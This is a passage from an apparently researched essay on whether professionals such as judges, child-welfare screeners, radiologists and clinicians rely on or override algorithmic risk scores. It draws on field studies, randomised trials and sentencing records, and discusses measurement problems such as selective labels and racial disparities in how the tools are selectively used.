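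Experiments are also short, so participants seldom go through months of false alarms. *Qualitative analysis of a remote monitoring intervention for managing heart failure* reports interviews with 16 clinicians who received automatic alerts about their patients. All of them thought that only a small number of alerts needed action, and one put it at perhaps three in ten. After a year of mostly needless alerts, a doctor will probably pay less attention to the next one than a participant who is new to the software. Experience can also increase use. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Kenya, used an AI tool in 4% of visits at first and in 47% eight months later.

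Participants in the standard experiment decide alone, whereas the Douglas County teams discussed each report and sometimes guessed the score before looking at it. One caseworker guessed 8 out of 20, heard that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." People who have just agreed on a decision aloud may be slower to abandon it than a participant who has only typed in a number. But one uneasy colleague can reopen the discussion, and can cite a high score as a reason to do so.

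Since most of these differences can push either way, a laboratory figure is neither a floor nor a ceiling for reliance in a department.

### Two radiologists with a weight of zero

Weight on advice requires a numerical estimate, so suppose two radiologists each put the chance that a spot on a scan is cancer at 10%. The software marks the spot and gives 60%, but both stay at 10%. Each has moved 0 of a possible 50 points, so each has a weight on advice of zero. The first signed her report without considering the mark, while the second zoomed in, followed the spot through the neighbouring slices, recognised a piece of bone and kept her estimate.

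If the spot had been a nodule, the second radiologist would probably have found it and raised her figure, and the first would still have said 10%. A hospital would also need to respond to the two radiologists differently. It might give the first more time or better training, while the second is already using the software as its designers hoped.

Data from many cases would distinguish the two, but an average can still mislead. Suppose the software gives 60% to twenty spots, of which five are nodules that need a call-back, and every radiologist starts at 10%. The first stays at 10% on every spot, so her average weight is 0. The second moves to 60% on the five nodules and stays at 10% on the other fifteen, for an average of 0.25. A third radiologist never examines a mark but always moves a quarter of the way toward the software's rating, so she ends at 22.5% on every spot and also averages 0.25.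 If the hospital calls back patients rated above 50%, the second radiologist calls back the five who need it and the third calls back nobody.

Researchers can tell the second and third radiologists apart by looking at how the weights vary from case to case, or at how often each changed their judgment when the software was wrong. Knowing when the software was wrong requires the right answers, which a department often doesn't have. Telling the first two apart on a single case requires watching them or recording their zooming and scrolling.

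### Shifts too small to watch

Observers can see how a team reaches a decision, but they cannot see a small average change in what teams decide. Suppose a risk score raises the share of reports that teams investigate from 30% to 34%. In 200 reports, half of them with a score, that would mean four extra investigations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. In 4,700 reports split the same way, it would mean about 94 extra investigations, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. Even then, nobody present could tell which investigations were the extra ones, because each would look like an ordinary close call.

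Fieldwork and experiment can be compared in Douglas County because the transcripts came from within a larger randomised trial. They cover 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to the score. The teams welcomed scores that matched their own view, found middling ones "useless", and explained away most of the rest. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed. In both, the team had meant to close the report but decided to look further after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. At that rate, a county with 4,000 reports would change about 39 decisions. In the larger trial, teams were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases when they had the score.

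The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. The sample of 207 reports is too small to support that conclusion, because the margin of error includes an increase of about 80% in the odds of an investigation for every ten extra points.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a similar shift in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. If the highest-risk group were 5% of referrals, the whole county would receive about four such referrals a week, and a visiting researcher would see very few of them.

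*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, covering 4,681 cases, of a score similar to Douglas County's and from the same developers. Teams of about six could consult the score, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 29% lower among the children whose teams had access to it. Weight on advice, which measures movement toward the advice, would also have missed this change and come out near zero, because access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation or lead teams to investigate high-scoring children more often.

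The teams typed notes as they talked, and Grimon and Mills analysed the text. With the score available, teams paid more attention to all the children in a report, to which adult had custody, and to what was new in the call. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left the teams free to think about the current allegation. Attention was part of the planned study, since the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for randomised trials, lists the number of characters typed and the time per decision among the main outcomes. But typed notes show only what someone thought worth writing down. Recordings would show more, but they would also remind people that somebody is listening, and one Douglas County caseworker told another, "this is why they're watching us."

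### What professionals report and what records show

Garrett and Monahan compared judges' stated attitudes with sentencing records in *Judging Risk*. Virginia's sentencing tool applies to people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines recommend prison or jail. If a person's score is low enough, the tool recommends an alternative, which the judge is free to refuse. The state's sentencing commission gave the researchers its data on 8,443 eligible people for fiscal year 2016.

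| | Scored low risk | Scored higher risk | No form on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,396 | 4,020 | 1,027 |
| Received an alternative sentence | 1,433 (42%) | 941 (23%) | 408 (40%) |

Between November 2017 and January 2018, Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten said they were familiar with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result when sentencing these offenders, and another third said they usually did. Yet 58% of the people the tool recommended for an alternative did not get one.

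A judge can consider a recommendation and reject it, so these answers may all be honest. The records also leave it unclear how much the tool mattered. Low-risk people received alternatives more often than higher-risk people, but the tool counts things such as age and earlier convictions, which judges might have considered without it. Many sentences also began as plea bargains. Of the cases with no form, 62% had a written plea agreement, compared with 39% of the others, so some of what looks like a judge's response to the tool may have come from a prosecutor. Many of the alternatives still involved incarceration, since 47% of the low-risk people who received one went to a local jail instead of prison.

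Judges differed widely, with one giving 7% of low-risk offenders alternatives and another giving them to 85%. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not tell whether the judges who said they always considered the tool were the ones who followed it. Matching each judge's answers to that judge's sentences would have been a much stronger test, though fewer judges might have replied.

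In the survey, seven in ten judges rated the treatment programmes and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more of them would change their sentencing. Garrett and Monahan found in the records that courts in areas with more mental health and drug treatment did use alternative sentences more. In the standard experiment, nothing like a full treatment programme stops a participant who is persuaded by the advice from changing her number.

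In Kenya, Obong'o and colleagues combined the logs of 258,106 visits to Penda Health's 16 clinics with interviews, a focus group and sessions that traced each step of a consultation. Clinicians could press a button in the patient's electronic record to get comments from a large language model. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of the ratings were positive. But they used the tool in only 21.7% of visits over the eight months. The ratings alone would suggest that nearly everybody liked the tool, but they don't measure how often clinicians used it.

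The interviews help explain this, since clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. They also revealed faults that barely show in the ratings. The software sometimes recommended medicines that were not available in Kenya, and four clinicians said it misidentified drugs, for example by treating a cough syrup as an antibiotic. People can also overstate their use in interviews. Eighteen described relying on the tool for several kinds of task, but the logs show that even at peak use, more than half of visits did not involve the tool.

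The researchers attribute some of the non-use to overconfidence, but they did not track patient outcomes, so they cannot show that the skipped cases needed the tool. Penda later made the software run automatically at points such as diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without this version over 39,849 visits, and independent physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer errors among clinicians who had it. With the new version, clinicians no longer decide whether to ask for advice, which brings the clinic closer to the conditions of an experiment.

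Records can also disagree. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared caseworkers' scores on a widely used risk assessment with their written notes on the same families and found significant discrepancies. A researcher who had only the scores would have misjudged what the caseworkers thought. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, the plan for a study of opioid overdose alerts, includes alert logs, doctors' written comments when they override an alert, and interviews, which should make it easier to tell considered overrides from reflexive ones.

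### Is the aversion in the person?

Some fieldworkers object to the word "aversion". Pruss writes that experiments on algorithm aversion have concentrated on the individual and the algorithm and neglected the social setting. In her account of Pennsylvania's judges, the causes of non-use were organisational, so measuring the judges' confidence in algorithms would have missed them. On this view, calling a judge averse to a tool attributes an organisational problem to the judge's psychology. That attribution also affects who gets blamed. The researcher quoted in UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* says that people tend to blame workers or agencies for the shortcomings of child-welfare risk assessments, although agencies had to work out for themselves how to combine a hard number with clinical judgment.

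In Douglas County, the software calculated scores once a day, when the offices closed, so some reports that arrived after 5 pm never got one. A count of decisions made without a score would include these reports, even though caseworkers' attitudes played no part. At Penda, clinicians who had at first feared that the tool would replace them told interviewers that training, support from colleagues and improvements to the software had changed their minds.

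The fieldworkers' argument has limits, however. Dietvorst's participants turned away from a better model even though they had no employer, mandate or backlog to influence them. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team criticise a score that agreed with its own view, although a score that leaves out the current report is just as limited when it agrees. The teams seem to have been defending views they had already formed, as people ordinarily do. The county may have strengthened this habit by telling teams to open the score only after they had discussed the case. It had also taught them, in a three-hour training, that the score left out the current report, so teams that gave this as a reason for discounting the score were partly repeating their training.

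An experiment inside a department could separate the two explanations. The same caseworkers would see the score before discussing some cases and after discussing others, in random order. If their use of the score changed a great deal, the procedure would explain more than their attitudes. The experiment would still measure reliance rather than aversion in the strict sense, which requires a comparison with human advice that fieldworkers seldom have. For example, nobody knows whether Virginia's judges would have followed the same recommendation more often if it had come from a probation officer.

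## Were professionals right to set the tools aside?

The people sentenced in Virginia had the most at stake in whether judges were right to depart from their tool's recommendations. To find out whether the judges were right, a researcher has to know what happened after the decision and estimate what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation. Economists have done this in some American courts, because courts record new arrests and missed hearings and sometimes assign cases to judges almost at random.

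### Outcomes that nobody sees

Only some of a judge's overrides can be checked against what happened next. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and the police arrest him a month later, the judge seems to have been wrong. But if the judge jails someone whom the tool would have released, that person has no chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime outside, so nobody learns whether the judge was right. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the selective labels problem. The labels are the recorded outcomes, and the decisions under study determine whose outcomes are recorded.

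In an invented example, a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) missed a hearing or were arrested again. A risk tool would also have released 80 people, including 70 of those the judge released, and 12 of those 70 got into trouble. The judge kept the other ten in jail, so we can't observe how they would have behaved. If none of the ten would have got into trouble, the tool's rate would have been 12 in 80, or 15%, and the judge should have followed it. If all ten would have, the rate would have been 22 in 80, or 27.5%, and the judge was right to overrule it.

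Released defendants who look similar on paper cannot show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, since the judge may have jailed them for a reason that the data do not record. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) filled this gap in a set of bail records by assuming first the best and then the worst possible behaviour. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

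The missing outcomes also affect how judges behave. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistakes can come to light only when the judge was lenient. McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. No one can know whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him. A judge who expects blame only for releases has a reason to detain more people than the risk justifies.

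Researchers can get around the problem when defendants are randomly assigned to judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe starting with the defendants whom lenient judges released and having an algorithm choose which of them to jail, until the release rate matches that of stricter judges. Researchers then compare the crimes of the remaining defendants with those of the defendants whom the stricter judges released. Both groups were released, so researchers can observe what they did. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that algorithms predict risk much more accurately than judges in such comparisons. But the comparisons test an algorithm deciding alone, so they don't show whether judges who have seen a score are right to override it.

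### Bail judges who overruled the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, those with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges released 54% of these defendants anyway and detained 12% of those the algorithm would have released.

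A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with it about who is risky. To avoid counting this as an error, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed a hearing or been arrested again if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

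They estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see 14% of them get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 16%, the rate the algorithm would have had if it released this group. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges in this city already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to go far.

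On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. Among the people they released, the rate of missed hearings and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges lost accuracy by overriding the algorithm, while the other 10% did better than it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new arrests for violence.

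This strongly supports the psychologists' view that professionals who depart from a good tool are usually mistaken. The tool was only a points table, yet its scores predicted trouble about as well as a much more complicated machine-learning model did. The result also rebuts, at least for bail, the argument that judges know things the software doesn't, because all these judges had the extra information and most used it badly.

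The better judges resembled the others in politics, experience and demographic background, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, they also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

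The weaker judges also reacted more strongly after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points over the next two work periods, while the better judges' rate hardly changed, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A court that accepted these findings might want to let only its best judges override the recommendation, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

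The city's judges also had less evidence than many professionals who overrule software. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes. A radiologist who rejects a mark after following it through the neighbouring slices of a scan has much better evidence. The harm from ignoring a tool also depends on what following it would have achieved. Pennsylvania's judges probably lost little accuracy by ignoring the text box on their sentencing form, since the reports it recommended seldom changed a sentence.

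Pushing judges to follow a tool does not necessarily help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, apparently to protect themselves from voters. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests changed little, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

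### Lenient sentences for the young in Virginia

A bail judge in that city had one lawful aim, to release as many people as possible without missed hearings or new crimes. A sentencing judge may also consider blame, remorse and the defendant's circumstances, so a departure from a risk tool is harder to call a mistake.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, evaluated the Virginia sentencing tool whose later use Garrett and Monahan surveyed. Virginia lengthened sentences for violent crimes in the 1990s and, to free prison beds, set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The tool, which went statewide in July 2002, was meant to identify these offenders. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

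Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups differed little except in the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, although fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion were diverted.

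They then estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for it with offenders who were not, before and after the launch. A change that appeared only among the eligible would probably be due to the tool. They found no change in how many eligible people went to jail or prison, or for how long. Judges had shortened sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high scores, and these changes cancelled out. A brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) puts the diversion rate at 34% before the tool and 33% after it.

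The researchers found no robust evidence that moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced new felony convictions in the three years after sentencing, even though this shift should have reduced crime. They checked whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would have offset the effect of locking them up, and found that it didn't. They also found that reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in it.

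This was partly because judges were lenient with the young. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so defendants under 23 tended to have high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they regard young people as less to blame. Relative to older defendants, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points after the launch, and their sentences rose by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

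This leniency looks like an error if the only measure is crime prevented, but a judge could believe every score and still refuse to lock someone up for longer just for being 20. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term omitted payoff bias for the error of evaluating decisions only by the outcome an algorithm predicts when the decision-maker had several goals. They think earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' mistakes in this way.

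The judges' choices still harmed some defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the published version of the article, conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. By departing from the tool, judges spared some young defendants longer sentences but jailed others, presumably mostly older, whom it would have diverted. How to weigh one group against the other is a moral question that better predictions would not answer.

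Mercy cannot explain all of the departures, however. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The disparities grew in the courts where judges responded to the tool most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

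### Selective leniency in Kentucky and New York

Kentucky's experience shows why judges might follow a recommendation that gives them no new information. Its judges could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. According to McKay, judges had been releasing only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

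Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that did not, before and after the law. An earlier version (Albright 2023) reported that bail without money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Albright also compared defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Those with 13 points got the lenient recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their risk was almost the same. After allowing for judges who had not consulted the risk levels before the law required it, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30–40% more common in these marginal cases.

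The most telling cases involved people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without help that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient bail became about 15 points more common for them too. Albright attributes this to a change in who would be blamed. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to the legislature. The judges Esthappan interviewed used scores in much the same way.

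Results from Virginia's separate tool for sex offences fit this explanation. The tool could only lengthen the recommended sentence, and only for people with higher scores, but sentences became shorter on average after its launch. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, though they could not rule out other explanations.

Albright's figures cover judges' decisions, not what the defendants did next, and they do not show that judges followed the recommendation consistently. In their brief, Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released in Kentucky rose from 63% to 67%, though full use of the recommendations could have raised it by 37 points. Albright's slides on the same research show that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants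 with the same risk.

Such selective use can create an inequality that would not arise if professionals always followed the tool or always ignored it. Suppose a court has 100 Black and 100 white defendants with identical scores, and its judges would release 60 of each without a tool. A new tool recommends release for all 200. If the judges always follow it, they release 100 of each, and if they always ignore it, they release 60 of each. But if they follow it selectively and release 15 more white defendants and only 5 more Black defendants than they would have without it, they release 75 white and 65 Black defendants, a gap of ten percentage points.

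In this example everyone is at least as well off as before, so whether selective use is worse than no tool depends on how much the gap matters. Kentucky's results may have been worse. According to Pruss, the tool increased racial disparities and in the end did not increase the number of releases. If so, some white defendants gained from a reform meant to help both groups, and some Black defendants may have lost.

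New York City had a similar experience with a tool it introduced in November 2019. The previous tool had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that judges still released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher. Their research centre helped build the tool, so they have an interest in blaming the judges. Judges may also have had lawful reasons for departing from some of the recommendations, and the gap in release rates does not show how often this was the case.

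### Child-protection scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, human discretion seems to have narrowed a racial gap. Call screeners there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect the county should investigate. Pruss cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the screeners passed on Black and white children for investigation at more similar rates than the algorithm would have. They did this by considering the whole case and allowing for what the algorithm left out.

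Screeners can also protect families from an incorrect score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the decisions people made when the algorithm's scores were wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite their study to suggest that a person may sometimes have an advantage over the algorithm because she has a wider range of information, even if it has learned from many more cases.

A faulty data feed might give a risk score of 3 out of 20 to a family from whom a court removed two children last year. A screener who knows the family's history should ignore that score, however accurate the tool usually is. If she ignored every score that surprised her, she would catch this error but also reject correct scores she could have learned from. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city probably came closer to ignoring every surprising score.

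A narrower racial gap does not show that screeners kept children safe, and the selection problem makes safety difficult to measure. If the county doesn't investigate a family, neglect may come to light only when somebody calls again. An agency that judged its screeners by confirmed neglect would therefore have no outcome for many of the children they had decided not to visit.

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial largely avoided this problem by counting hospital admissions for injuries, which hospitals record whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Children whose teams had a score had fewer of these admissions, and this is better evidence of a benefit to children than the narrower racial gap in Allegheny County.

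### Dismissed marks and alerts

The selection problem also arises in hospitals. When a breast radiologist dismisses a mark the software has made on a mammogram, she doesn't order a biopsy, so if the mark was a cancer, nobody will know until symptoms appear or a later screening finds it. If she acts on a harmless mark, the biopsy reveals her mistake within weeks. A department's records will therefore tend to make ignoring the software look wiser than it was. A randomised screening trial can correct for this if it follows every woman for long enough to count the cancers that emerge between screenings.

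Studies where the correct answer is known suggest that a good prediction alone is not enough to improve professionals' decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions did not help professional radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless they also received contextual information. Without that context, radiologists who ignored the predictions would have lost little accuracy on average.

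How much a tool helps also depends on how it presents its advice. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a 1999 study in which Jiang and colleagues improved doctors' diagnoses by presenting an algorithm's mammogram results in ways the doctors were used to seeing. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues tested several ways of presenting results and found one with which doctor and algorithm together did better than either alone. A doctor might therefore be right to ignore a result that would be worth using if it were presented better.

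Medical guidelines raise a similar question, since they are also general rules that experts may overrule. Abaluck and colleagues, as summarised by Angelova and colleagues, found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. Many physicians did no better than chance. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Since they have good reason to choose well for themselves, some of their departures may reflect knowledge that is missing from the guidelines.

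Sepsis alerts are even harder to evaluate, because a response can prevent the event that the alert predicted. If a nurse phones the physician, who gives antibiotics early enough, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the alert will be recorded as a false alarm. The same alert will be recorded as correct if the physician ignores the call and the patient becomes ill. The software may therefore look less accurate in a hospital where staff respond well.

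Whether physicians should ignore an alarm depends on how harmful a missed case is, as well as on how often the alarm is false. At the setting that Duke's hospital chose for Sepsis Watch, about 20% of the patients marked as high-risk had sepsis. A physician who dismissed 100 such calls would avoid about 80 needless checks but, if nobody would have caught the other cases without the calls, would miss about 20 cases of sepsis. Dismissing them all would then be a mistake if one missed case were more than four times as bad as one needless check, and it is surely far worse than that.

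But Duke's physicians said they thought about sepsis constantly. If they already suspected it in 18 of the 20 patients, only two of the 100 calls would alert them to a case they didn't suspect, and the other 98 would be interruptions. A missed case would then have to be 49 times as bad as an interruption to justify answering every call. That may still be true of a disease that kills, but it is much less clear, especially if the interruptions delay care for other patients.
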